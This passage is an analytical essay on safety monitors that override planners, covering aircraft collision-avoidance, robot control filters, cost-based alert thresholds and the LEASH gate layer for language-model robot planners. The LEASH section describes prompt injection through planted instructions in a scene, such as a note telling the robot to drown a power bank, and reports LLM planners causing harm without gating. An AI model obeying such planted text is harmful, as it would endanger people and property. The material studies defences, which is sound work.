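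*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) formalizes this preference by counting an activation as free of nuisance only if it comes at the last second and pushes at least one control to its limit before the closest approach. By that standard, the gentle filter with α = 1 would be a nuisance on every approach to a shelf. Fighter pilots and people who move glassware want different things from a minimal correction, and there is no mathematical way to decide which is better.

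The pilot has final authority and can switch Auto GCAS off or override a recovery. This is nearly the opposite of the previous view, in which the planner must never be able to bypass the monitor. One reason for the difference is that a pilot may have good reason to fly low, and can't interfere with the system while unconscious.

### Saves and nuisance activations

In Air Force tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS flew 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*. In service, it has saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots according to Wetsig, in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, whose latest confirmed save was in July 2020. AFRL's undated web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system,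 gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. For comparison, Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, reports 34 F-16 crashes of the kind Auto GCAS is meant to prevent, and 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004.

An override usually removes the evidence of whether it was necessary, but some cases are fairly clear. In May 2016, a trainee lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the recovery had already started when the trainee woke and began to pull up himself. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, could not tell at first whether the pilot or the system had saved the jet. They worked it out afterwards from the cockpit recording.

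Nuisance activations are harder to count. Neither Wetsig nor Lockheed Martin gives a figure. On Fighter Sweep, a website about fighter aviation, a former member of a test squadron recalled three nuisance recoveries in 1,000 flying hours. As a very rough estimate, if the same rate held for 600 aircraft flying 300 hours a year each, the flying time Griffin and colleagues assumed in their cost estimates, there would be about 540 nuisance recoveries a year, against roughly two confirmed saves. One pilot's recollection is weak evidence, and test squadrons probably fly harder than most. But even if the true rate were ten times lower, nuisance recoveries would outnumber saves by about 30 to 1.

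Pilots apparently tolerate such odds because a false recovery is brief and they can cancel it. Ground collisions are so rare that hardly any monitor could do much better. The F-16 record therefore supports late correction as a way to make false alarms rare and tolerable, but it doesn't show that most activations are necessary.

An aircraft that manoeuvres less sharply has to start its recovery sooner. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) covers small civil aircraft, whose autopilots generally stay below 2 g. In a limited test programme of 53 flights, an experimental version of the system that could choose among several escape routes still had few nuisance activations. The reachability filter has the same advantage over a single fallback, since having more escape routes allows it to intervene later.

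### Searching for the nearest safe plan

Auto GCAS depends on a terrain map and a good model of the aircraft. Many newer robots have only camera images and a learned planner. Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, adapt minimal correction to such robots with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop after a given sequence of actions:

1. The planner proposes a plan several actions long.
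2. The world model predicts what would follow, and a small additional network, which serves as the monitor, scores the risk of each stage.
3. If every score is within the threshold, the robot carries out the plan unchanged.
4. If any score is too high, the system searches for alternatives in three rounds of 128 candidates. It discards those that fail the same risk test and picks the one closest to the original plan.
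5. If no candidate passes, the robot stands still or takes a low-risk candidate, depending on the settings.

The same test triggers the search and decides which plans are acceptable. If a plan passes, the closest acceptable plan is the plan itself, so a search would only return it. Deng and colleagues prove that skipping the search in these cases does not change the robot's behaviour. They also ran 1,968 pairs of trials, with a search at every step in one run and only after alarms in the other. The actions were identical in every pair, and searching only after alarms used 18–70% less computing time.

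They tested the design on five simulated tasks. A safe arrival means the robot reached its goal without breaking a safety limit on the way, for example by entering a forbidden zone.

| Task | Safe arrivals: planner alone / with search | Runs with a violation: planner alone / with search |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 75.5% / 88.2% | 21.5% / 2.3% |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 8.5% / 50.2% | 84.5% / 37.8% |
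| Crossing unfamiliar mazes | 50.0% / 77.3% | 50.0% / 8.6% |
| Moving a cube | 97.5% / 97.9% | 2.3% / 1.1% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 75.6% / 75.7% | 16.5% / 15.4% |

The gains are large on the first three tasks and small on the last two, where many runs began with no hazard nearby. An arm that still breaks a limit in 38% of runs is far from safe. The promise to leave safe behaviour alone applies only to plans that the monitor scores as safe, and those scores are sometimes wrong. At the settings Deng and colleagues report, the monitor wrongly flagged between 2% and 11% of safe candidate plans, depending on the task, and missed between 4% and 21% of hazardous ones.

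The fairest test of minimal correction is a comparison between the search, which stays close to the planner's command, and a controller that switches to a separate recovery mode. In the two rooms, the switching controller had about as few violations as the search but arrived safely in only 74.7% of runs, against 88.2%. In the mazes, it arrived safely in 58.1% of runs, against 77.3% for the search. With the arm, the two had nearly equal rates of safe arrival, but the switching controller broke a limit in 22% of runs and the search in 38%. Staying close to the planner's command helped the robot finish its task, but made the arm somewhat less safe.

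### When no command passes

Sometimes every available command is too risky. In the barrier example, suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second when the gap is 1.5 metres. With α = 1, the margin may shrink at no more than 1.0 metre per second, so the robot has to back away at at least 0.5 metres per second. If a wall blocks its retreat, the monitor cannot choose the nearest permitted command because none exists.

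Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, have a simple answer. Their controller estimates, for each candidate action, the risk ρ of a safety violation in the near future. It rejects any action with a risk above 0.25 and chooses the most valuable of the rest. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest risk. Risk also affects the value of the actions that pass, because the controller has several estimates of what each action is worth and combines the extremes:

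value = (1 − ρ) × highest estimate + ρ × lowest estimate

A nearly harmless action therefore gets the benefit of the doubt, and a riskier one does not.

Liu and colleagues tested this in two kinds of simulation. In the first, the controller gave insulin to 10 virtual patients in each of two age groups for 14 days. Adults spent 82.0% of the time in the healthy glucose range, compared with 77.3% under PPO, a standard learning method without the gate. But they spent 4.2% of the time with dangerously low glucose, compared with 2.2% under PPO. Adolescents did better on both measures. In the second, a navigation task, the gate cut the average safety cost from 110 to 37, but the task reward fell from 11.4 to 5.4.

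These results support the rule only indirectly, because the controller chooses among its own candidate actions and does not correct a separate planner. Nor was the gate a last resort, since predicted risk was above the threshold at 48% of steps in the glucose simulation. Taking the least risky action when no candidate passes makes sense for a robot, since freezing in front of an approaching person may be worse than edging aside. But that action can still be very dangerous, so a designer would want the robot to sound an alarm too.

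### Robots stuck by their own filter

A filter that always makes the smallest possible correction can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from ever reaching its goal. If the goal is directly behind a pillar and the planner commands 1.5 metres per second straight ahead, the barrier function slows the robot smoothly until it is almost stationary, half a metre from the pillar. The robot then stays there, because the planner keeps commanding forward motion and the filter keeps reducing it to nothing.

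Deng and colleagues show why this happens. Let the planner command a speed v straight at a wall, and suppose the robot could instead slide along the wall at speed w. The squared distance between the two commands is

v² + w²

which is smallest when w = 0. By this measure the nearest safe command is always to stop, and any detour counts as a larger change. Their remedy is to add a penalty for changing the speed:

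v² + w² + (w − v)²

This is smallest at w = v/2, where it equals 1.5v², compared with 2v² for stopping. The robot therefore now slides along the wall at half speed.

In the mazes, with everything else equal, the new measure cut unnecessary standstills from 2.1 to 0.7 per run and raised safe arrivals from 72.1% to 75.8%, but it also raised violations from 7.6% to 9.1%. Safe arrivals barely changed in the other two tasks that included this comparison. The new measure also fails in deep dead ends, where the way out starts with a long move away from the goal and no plan close to the original helps.

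Defenders of minimal correction can reply that finding a way around an obstacle is the planner's job. If the filter has been reducing the command to zero for several seconds, it should report this, and the planner should choose another route. That is reasonable for a fixed pillar, but it requires a planner that can use the report.

Some places are impassable no matter how good the planner is. A robot 0.6 metres wide that must keep 0.5 metres from everything needs an opening of 1.6 metres, far wider than an ordinary door. Engineers can get it through by letting it pass closer to fixed objects than to people, provided it slows down.

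### Cautious layers and late corrections

The trouble grows when several components each add a safety margin. Kim and colleagues made this point about two gates that each apply their strictest rule, and the barrier formula illustrates the size of the effect. At a true gap of 1.5 metres, the filter with α = 1 allows 1.0 metre per second. If the vision system subtracts 0.2 metres for camera error and the tracker subtracts another 0.3 in case the person steps forward, the filter receives a gap of 1.0 metre and allows 0.5 metres per second. If a speed limiter then halves that speed near people, the robot moves at 0.25 metres per second. These individually defensible allowances have cut the speed by three quarters.

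The remedy is to keep the allowances in one place, where an engineer can see the total. If the two errors are independent, they will seldom both be at their worst at the same time, so a combined allowance of √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 metres may be enough, instead of the 0.5 metres that comes from adding them. The smaller allowance provides a statistical guarantee rather than a worst-case one.

Waiting until the last moment has the opposite weakness, because it leaves no margin for error in the model. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 2. The reachability filter still waits until the gap is 1.06 metres. The robot now needs 0.75 metres to stop, so it stops 0.31 metres from the obstacle, closer than the 0.5-metre limit allows. The barrier filter with α = 1 starts slowing earlier than a dry floor requires and never needs more than 1.5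 metres per second squared, so it still keeps the full gap on the wet floor.

Engineers can give a reachability filter the same protection by computing it with the worst braking they expect. If they assume 1.5 metres per second squared, the filter acts at 1.25 metres instead of 1.06. That is a small drawback when they know roughly how bad the brakes can get. It is harder to bound what a person in a doorway might do. This is less of a problem for Auto GCAS, because hills are mapped and don't move.

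Errors in a learned monitor can also make a robot too cautious. Deng and colleagues changed the lighting or halved the resolution of the camera images in six tests, and in five of them the search still improved on the planner alone. The exception was the two-room task at half resolution, where the doorway was blurred and the system kept resorting to cautious fallbacks. The robot arrived safely in 56.5% of those runs, compared with 62% for the planner alone.

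## The view that a warning should be acted on only when acting costs less

Under the previous two views, the decision to intervene depends on the hazard. Under a third, it also depends on the downsides of intervening. Stopping prevents an injury if the object ahead is a person but only delays a delivery if it is a coat, and the robot can't tell which it is when the warning comes. Supporters of this view think the robot should stop only if continuing would be worse on average.

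### The break-even probability

Suppose that a monitor has given a warning, and that the nominal command now has a probability q of doing harm. Call the harm H and the cost of a needless override C, and let e be the share of harmful cases in which the override would prevent the harm. The robot should override when

q × e × H > (1 − q) × C

The left side is the average harm that overriding would prevent, and the right side is the average cost of overriding for nothing. Solving for q gives the threshold:

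q > C / (C + eH)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and the override always works, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If the override works only half the time, perhaps because the robot is often too close to stop, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 49.5), or about 2%. The robot should brake less readily in this case because each stop has the same downside as before but prevents half as much harm. The better remedy is to drive more slowly, so that the override works more often. If an override causes as much harm as it prevents, e is zero and no warning can justify it, however certain.

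At the doorway, one warning in 22 was correct, so stopping for every warning is worthwhile if hitting somebody is more than 21 times as bad as a needless stop. Almost anyone would say it is, but they might not favor stopping every time if the robot could hit only a stack of empty boxes.

A robot can use the same arithmetic to choose between milder and stronger responses. Suppose H is still 99 and a needless stop still costs 1, while slowing down needlessly costs 0.1 and slowing prevents 60% of the harm. Slowing is then better than carrying on once q passes 0.17%, and stopping is better than slowing once q passes 2.2%. A robot with these costs would slow down for weak warnings and stop for strong ones, much like the warehouse robot with two radar zones.

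Estimating q is difficult. A monitor's score of 0.6 can't be treated as a 60% probability unless somebody has checked how often harm follows such scores, and when harm is rare, that check requires many cases. Somebody would also have to agree to let the robot ignore warnings during the test. Even if it ignored 300 independent warnings of one kind without harm, an engineer could be 95% confident only that the true probability of harm is below about 1%.

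### Kuchar's trade-off curve

The threshold settles whether acting on a warning is better than ignoring it, but a robot on its way to a door could also act half a second later. James Kuchar worked out a way to draw that choice in his MIT doctoral thesis, *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems* (1995). His system operating characteristic curve plots two probabilities for an alert given at a particular moment:

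- the probability that it would be unnecessary, meaning that no accident would have happened without it;
- the probability that it would succeed, meaning that no accident would follow it.

An alert can be both, and most unnecessary alerts are both. Winder and Kuchar (2004), in *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, trace how the probabilities change as a vehicle heads towards an accident. The invented figures below show how they might change for the robot at the doorway if somebody is behind the frame.

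| Gap to the person | Alert would be unnecessary | Alert would succeed | Reduction in accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 99.5% | 100% | 0.5 points |
| 2 m | 95% | 99.9% | 4.9 points |
| 1 m | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| 0.5 m | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

On a graph with the first probability on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the robot starts in the top right corner. It moves left as the danger becomes clearer, then down as it runs out of room to stop. Once the accident is unavoidable, it is at the bottom left. An alert would ideally come in the top left corner, where it is certain to be needed and certain to work, but few real systems get there.

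On the diagonal, where an alert is as likely to succeed as to be unnecessary, it causes as many accidents as it prevents. For a two-legged robot that falls on somebody in 1% of its sudden stops, an alert at 3 metres would succeed 99% of the time and be unnecessary 99.5% of the time. That is below the diagonal, so stopping at that distance would make an accident more likely.

The cost rule adds a second line just above the diagonal. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth giving when its chance of success is more than 1.01 times its chance of being unnecessary. In the table, the alert at 3 metres just fails this test and the others pass. *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) applies the curves to road vehicles, where engineers can use them to compare sensors or to compare swerving with braking.

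An alert that passes the test is better than no alert, but waiting might be better than both. Winder and Kuchar give the example of an aircraft whose autopilot may be about to fly into a mountain or climb safely over it. If the two paths will soon diverge, and there will still be time to pull up after they do, the system should wait to see which one the aircraft takes.

At the doorway, the chance of a person is one in 22, and a stop is sure to work now. Stopping at once costs 0.95 on average, nearly the full cost of a needless stop. The robot could instead wait a quarter of a second for an image clear enough to show whether a person is there. If a stop would still work 90% of the time by then, waiting costs an average of 1/22 × 10% × 99, or 0.45, so the robot should wait. If a stop would work only 70% of the time, waiting costs 1.35, so the robot should stop now.

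Winder and Kuchar make this comparison at every step by treating alerting as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They give an uneventful encounter the highest value, an alert that ends safely a lower one, and a collision the lowest. Necessary and unnecessary alerts get the same value because nobody can tell them apart afterwards. In simulated encounters between two aircraft closing at 440 knots, the method matched or outperformed existing design methods on both collisions and unnecessary alerts.

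### How ACAS X prices an alert

Aviation engineers have built the same idea into ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, which looks up the lowest-cost action in a table. Its predecessor, TCAS, is compulsory on large passenger aircraft. It extends each aircraft's path in a straight line and applies many hand-written rules. Both systems issue instructions to climb or descend, which the pilots carry out.

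Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how a computer fills in the table:

1. Engineers divide the possible encounters into as many as 10 million states, each with its own positions and speeds for the two aircraft.
2. They assign a large cost to a near collision and a small one to an alert, with further costs for reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb.
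3. The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision, where it already knows the cost of every state.
4. It moves back one time step. For each state and each action, it averages the costs of the states that could follow, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost of the action itself. It records the cheapest action and its cost.
5. It repeats the previous step, moving further back each time, until the table is full.

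The calculation about waiting at the doorway was one such step back. For ACAS X, the whole optimisation takes about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second and consults the table.

Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are nearly level with each other, the table sometimes delays the alert because it will soon be clearer which will end up higher. The delay avoids both needless alerts and instructions that the system would later have to reverse. In a simplified version that assumes pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, the table gives no alerts in the last five seconds, even when a collision is almost certain, because an override would come too late to work. The full model allows for pilots who react faster.

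In simulation, ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. But it gave 38% more alerts to aircraft approaching parallel runways, a procedure that the engineers had not explicitly modelled. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that a later version had a collision risk 59% below that of TCAS, with half as many alerts. ACAS X itself caused more than half of the remaining near collisions, so an override can do harm even when its penalties are carefully set.

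Experts set the penalties by reviewing the system's behavior and adjusting for what they disliked, not by studying what an alert is worth. This took 15 months and nine versions. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind that make a pilot climb or descend. The team then raised the general penalty for an alert and added another for instructions that differed sharply from what the aircraft was already doing. Disruptive alerts fell to 28% below the TCAS level.

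These numbers arguably record the experts' judgement without justifying it. They are still useful because a change to one cost carries through consistently to millions of states, whereas the last revision of the TCAS rules took nearly six years for a small number of changes.

### Replaying a robot's failures

A near collision is far worse than an alert. When a monitor predicts only that a robot will fail at its task, responding to the warning can be worse than letting the robot fail. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues designed *RESCUE* to measure this. They used two learned policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated arm. The arm made 1,562 runs, and 262 failed. The main tests were 481 runs with each policy on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies the conditions of standard tasks, for instance by adding sensor noise.

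The researchers compared responses from the same starting point:

1. They saved the complete state of the robot and the simulator every 8 or 10 steps.
2. They restored a saved state and let the policy continue, at least four times, with a little random noise in the arm's movements.
3. They restored it again and first ran a fixed recovery script, in which the arm froze, usually lowered and released what it was holding if the gripper was closed, drew back and settled. Then the policy resumed.
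4. They counted how often each response completed the task before the original limit of 220 steps.

They made 128,340 of these restarts from 10,083 saved states. They calculated the cost of a third response, abandoning the attempt and starting afresh, from the records of the runs. They also checked that restoring a state reproduced the original situation, and the arm's movements matched the recording exactly in all 3,000 replays.

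A saved state counted as recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the response being tested had at least a 50% chance of success from that state. The estimate allowed for the small number of restarts, so success in exactly half of them was not enough. The last recoverable state in a run is its recoverability horizon.

| Test condition | Failed runs | Recoverable at some point by continuing | Recoverable at some point by the script |
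|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with noisy movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with noisier movements | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures in the first condition, did not change it in the second, and reduced it in the other two. Whether a robot can still be saved therefore depends on the response as well as the robot's situation. A recovery movement that helps one robot may hinder another that would have recovered on its own.

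The chance to recover often passed early. In the first condition, the median horizon was step 44 if the policy continued and step 64 with the script. Where the arm later dropped the object, the horizon for continuing came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a person watching might have seen nothing wrong yet. Every real monitor gave its alarm after that horizon in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible. This is weaker evidence against the monitors than it may seem, because an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures with OpenVLA-OFT.

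### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

An alarm that comes too late to rescue a run can still save time, because the robot can abandon the attempt and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false-alarm rate at which this exactly breaks even:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [d × c × (T_f − t_d)] / [1 + c × (t_fa − T_s) + C_never]

Here p is the share of runs that fail. All costs are in resets, so one reset costs 1, and the researchers set the time for a typical successful run at 0.1. The table lists their inputs for a simple monitor that measures the time since the arm last moved more than a centimetre between checks.

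| Symbol | Meaning | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | share of runs that fail | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| d | share of failures with an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| c | cost of one step | 0.1/97 | 0.1/112 |
| T_f | length of a failed run, in steps | 220 | 220 |
| t_d | average step of a correct alarm | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| t_fa | average step of a false alarm | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| T_s | average length, if left alone, of the runs stopped by mistake | 116.0 | 128.9 |
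| C_never | cost per completed task without interventions | 0.2972 | 0.2551 |
| f* | break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| f | actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm saves 220 − 133 = 87 steps, equivalent to 0.090 resets. The monitor catches 87.9% of failures, so it saves an average of 0.079 resets per failure. A false alarm adds a reset and a whole new attempt, together equivalent to 1.297 resets, but spares the robot 54 steps, equivalent to 0.056 resets, so the net loss is 1.24 resets. There are 0.159 failed runs for every successful one, so the monitor saves 0.159 × 0.079 = 0.0125 resets per successful run. Dividing this by 1.24 gives 1.01%, the highest share of successful runs that the monitor can interrupt without losing more than it saves.

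Correct alarms save so little because a failed run ends in a reset anyway, so stopping early saves only the waiting time. The harm from a false alarm is therefore about 14 times the benefit of a correct one. By the threshold from the start of this section, the robot should abandon a run only if the probability that the alarm is right is at least 14/15, or about 93%. At the monitor's actual false-alarm rate, about two alarms in three were right, so acting on them made things worse, even though most people would call that a decent monitor.

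Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could raise false alarms in only 2.8–3.3% of successful runs with OpenVLA-OFT, and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5, before acting on its warnings became worse than ignoring them. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted.

### Good detection scores and higher costs

With OpenVLA-OFT, acting on the progress monitor's alarms added 0.084 resets per completed task, an increase of 28% over never intervening. Acting was still worse than never intervening when the researchers valued the time taken by a typical run at anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets.

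Other monitors failed for different reasons. One that used the policy's internal activity ranked failures well, but its threshold did not carry over to new runs, so it gave false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs instead of the intended 5% and added 0.50 resets per task. A monitor for π0.5 compared several proposed actions and raised an alarm when they disagreed. Its false-alarm rate of 2.3% would have been acceptable if it had caught every failure, but it still added 0.024 resets per task. A plain timer that stopped every unfinished OpenVLA-OFT run at step 168 added only 0.004.

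A developer using standard measures of detection would have seen little sign of this. The researchers applied five measures of accuracy and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and 61 of the 75 resulting verdicts were passes. When judged by cost, however, none of the 15 did better than never intervening. Five did better than random alarms of the same frequency, but so did a version of the progress monitor that the researchers had deliberately inverted. The 75 verdicts overlap, so they are not independent tests, but the contrast is still hard to dismiss.

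The scores are misleadingly high partly because every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a program that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers looked only at the early part of each run, the chance that the progress monitor would score a failed run above a successful one fell from 98% to 64%.

Running the recovery script after an alarm, instead of resetting, cut the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but acting was still not clearly worthwhile in the two main tests. The researchers also tried choosing each threshold to minimise cost. In five of eight cases, the resulting threshold was so strict that the monitor gave no alarms on new runs.

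Acting on alarms sometimes helped when failures were more common. In three of the six evaluations with noisy movements, acting on alarms from the monitor that read the policy's internal activity worked better than never intervening. The largest improvement, 0.043 resets per task, came in a condition where 34% of runs failed.

These results come from simulation, with penalties that the researchers chose and a single recovery script, and the calculation includes no injury or damage. Suppose that each failed run with OpenVLA-OFT also did damage equivalent to 0.6 resets, and that stopping at the alarm prevented it. The progress monitor would then break even at the same 7.25% false-alarm rate. A cracked plate could easily be worse than that, and an injured hand certainly would be, although such harm should also be far rarer than one run in seven. So *RESCUE* is good evidence against resetting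 a robot whenever it seems to be struggling, but it gives no reason to ignore a monitor that watches for people.

### Putting a price on an injury

Defenders of the cost rule argue that every threshold already weighs injury against delay, though many people would object to making that trade at all. If the override always works, a designer who sets the threshold at a 5% probability of harm is treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. A designer who refused any trade would have to set the threshold at zero, and the robot could then never move near people.

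A safety monitor's threshold can imply how bad a needless block is compared with a harmful action. The safety layer LEASH, for example, blocks a pour when its safety score is 0.3 or lower. If the scores were true probabilities that an action is safe, that threshold would mean that needlessly blocking a pour is 2.3 times as bad as allowing a harmful one. Its designers surely don't believe that. More likely the scores are not probabilities, in which case nobody can tell what trade-off the thresholds imply.

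TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, has a threshold of this kind near the ground. It suppresses some alerts during a low descent to avoid nuisance alarms, according to AVweb's *NTSB Warns Congress Over DCA Airspace Provision*. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport. The jet's TCAS had worked as designed, but its altitude limits prevented it from issuing an instruction to climb or descend, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

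The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, then reconsidered the limits. Its *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) concludes that the airliner version of ACAS X gives better alerts than TCAS and could keep giving instructions at lower altitudes. The NTSB has asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to study such a change, and to require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* summarizes a bill that addresses the possible drawbacks by having the FAA consider pilots' concentration at critical moments and the risk of conflicting alerts. Whoever sets the altitude limit is weighing a landing pilot's attention against the benefit of a warning, even without putting a number on it.

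The reply shows that some trade-off between injury and delay is unavoidable, but not that any particular trade-off is right. It also leaves out who bears the harm. The person behind the door suffers the injury while someone else gets the crate on time, and averaging over the two hides this.

Designers can partly meet that concern by limiting risk before weighing costs. Carpenter and Kuchar, in *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, set their alerts to sound whenever the probability of a collision exceeded an accepted level. They chose that level to allow one accident per 1,000 blunders that trigger alerts, the estimated rate for an existing runway-monitoring system. A robot designer could likewise rule out any action whose risk of injury exceeds a fixed limit, then use the cost rule to choose among the rest. Someone still has to pick the limit, but they can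 defend it by comparing it with risks people already accept, without having to say how many minutes of delay an injury is worth.

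## The view that the planner should decide how to respond

Someone asks a robot to put a cup of water on a coaster, and a laptop lies between the cup and the coaster. The planner proposes carrying the cup over the laptop, and the monitor gives a warning. The request is harmless, so the robot only needs a different route. The planner is the component most likely to find one because it has already worked out where everything is and what the person wants.

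Supporters of this view think a warning from the monitor should block only one action and let the planner decide what to do next. The planner cannot override the block, but it can try another way, ask a question or give up. A stronger version of the view holds that developers should train the planner itself to be cautious, so that it rarely proposes anything a monitor would have to block.

Because errors add up over a task, an unreliable monitor can also be more useful if it only blocks actions and lets the planner decide how to respond. Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects 2% of safe actions, its errors are independent, and a task takes 10 actions. If any rejection ends the task, the robot abandons about 18% of harmless tasks. If a rejection blocks only that one action, the planner can propose another, and it finishes the task after an average of 10.2 proposals instead of 10.

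### How LEASH divides the decisions

LEASH is a safety layer with three gates, which review tasks, actions and hard-to-undo operations. Zhu and colleagues named it after the idea of a lease because the planner has no standing permission to move the robot. Each approval covers only the task, action or operation under review.

Only the task gate, which scores the instruction together with the current camera images, can end a task. If the action gate rejects a proposal, the planner looks at the scene again and proposes something else. During a longer action, the software pauses the robot just before it opens its gripper or pours so that the commit gate can review that operation, because a release that looked safe when the action began may no longer be safe when the robot gets there.

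The planner and all three gates use the same written policy of 13 rules. One rule forbids carrying open drinks over things that must stay dry. Another requires the planner to treat writing in the scene as evidence about the scene, never as an instruction. When the gates reject a proposal, the planner receives only the rejection, with no reasons. Its guide forbids resubmitting the same action unchanged and discourages giving up merely because a gate blocked something.

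Zhu and colleagues leave most decisions to the planner because their gates are fast but not very good at telling safe actions from harmful ones. A robot may need ten or more reviews per task, and GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, took about 12 seconds for each. They therefore used decision models, which take 1.5 to 2 seconds because they return a score for a preset question instead of writing an answer. Their default, Jev, has no special training in physical safety, but they argue that its mistakes do limited damage when the planner is capable. If the gate rejects a safe action, the planner can propose another. The planner also rarely proposes harmful actions, so the gate has few chances to approve one.

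Jev's task gate, the only gate that can end a task, has the lowest measured accuracy. In simulation, it classified about 81% of instructions correctly, while a gate that approved everything would have scored about 62%. The task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, but it rarely blocked an acceptable one, so its ability to end tasks had few bad effects.

Across two of the planners, the gates lengthened the average simulated run from 245 seconds to 249 and accounted for less than 1% of its cost.

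### Results on five kinds of hazard

Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on their own benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 tasks for a simulated arm and 13 for a physical one. The tasks fall into five categories:

- **Harmful tasks**, which the robot should refuse, such as putting a phone in water.
- **Unsafe routes**, where the request is fine but the obvious way of doing it is not, as with the cup and the laptop.
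- **Sudden hazards**, such as a cat that jumps into the laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell towards it.
- **Planted instructions**, such as a note that tells the robot to put a power bank in water.
- **Memory**, where the danger depends on an earlier request. The robot moves a hot pan, for example, and then the person asks for the pan in their hands.

Human reviewers judged every run. They counted near-harm, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand, as harm. In the harmful tasks, they also counted any attempt to grasp the dangerous object as harm. A run was usually a safe success if the robot completed the instruction safely, but for a harmful task or a sudden hazard, the robot had to refuse or stop in time.

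Each planner made 276 simulated runs without LEASH and 276 with it. The table gives results for three of the four planners, first without LEASH and then with it.

| Category (runs) | GPT-6 Astra: harm | GPT-6 Astra: safe success | Gemini 4 Argon: harm | GPT-6 Luna: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks (87) | 11.5% / 0% | 88.5% / 100% | 2.3% / 1.1% | 82.8% / 20.7% |
| Unsafe routes (63) | 31.7% / 0% | 57.1% / 60.3% | 22.2% / 9.5% | 71.4% / 14.3% |
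| Sudden hazards (45) | 2.2% / 0% | 86.7% / 88.9% | 17.8% / 20.0% | 77.8% / 17.8% |
| Planted instructions (36) | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Memory (45) | 0% / 0% | 66.7% / 48.9% | 2.2% / 0% | 37.8% / 0% |
| All (276) | 11.23% / 0% | 78.99% / 80.80% | 9.06% / 5.80% | 61.23% / 12.68% |

The fourth planner, GPT-6.1 Sol, started with a higher harm rate than Astra and improved by more percentage points, from 18.48% to 1.45%. On the physical arm, Astra, Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 caused harm in 15–38% of runs without LEASH and in none with it. Each made only 13 runs, though, so the true rate with LEASH could still be as high as about 20%.

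LEASH gave Astra five more safe successes overall, a slight rise that came entirely from harmful tasks, where not causing harm automatically counts as success. Safe successes rose by ten on those tasks but fell from 141 to 136 across the other four categories combined, so the overall rise doesn't show that LEASH improved safety without reducing usefulness.

It is also hard to tell how much the gates contributed, because the planners without LEASH also lacked the written policy. The comparison therefore measures the rules and the gates together. Zhu and colleagues judged separate tests too expensive and studied the logs instead. When the task gate let a harmful task through, Astra and Sol refused it themselves every time. This suggests that much of the improvement came from giving a capable planner good rules, which supports trusting the planner with the decision but makes the gates look less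 important.

### When the planner does not find another way

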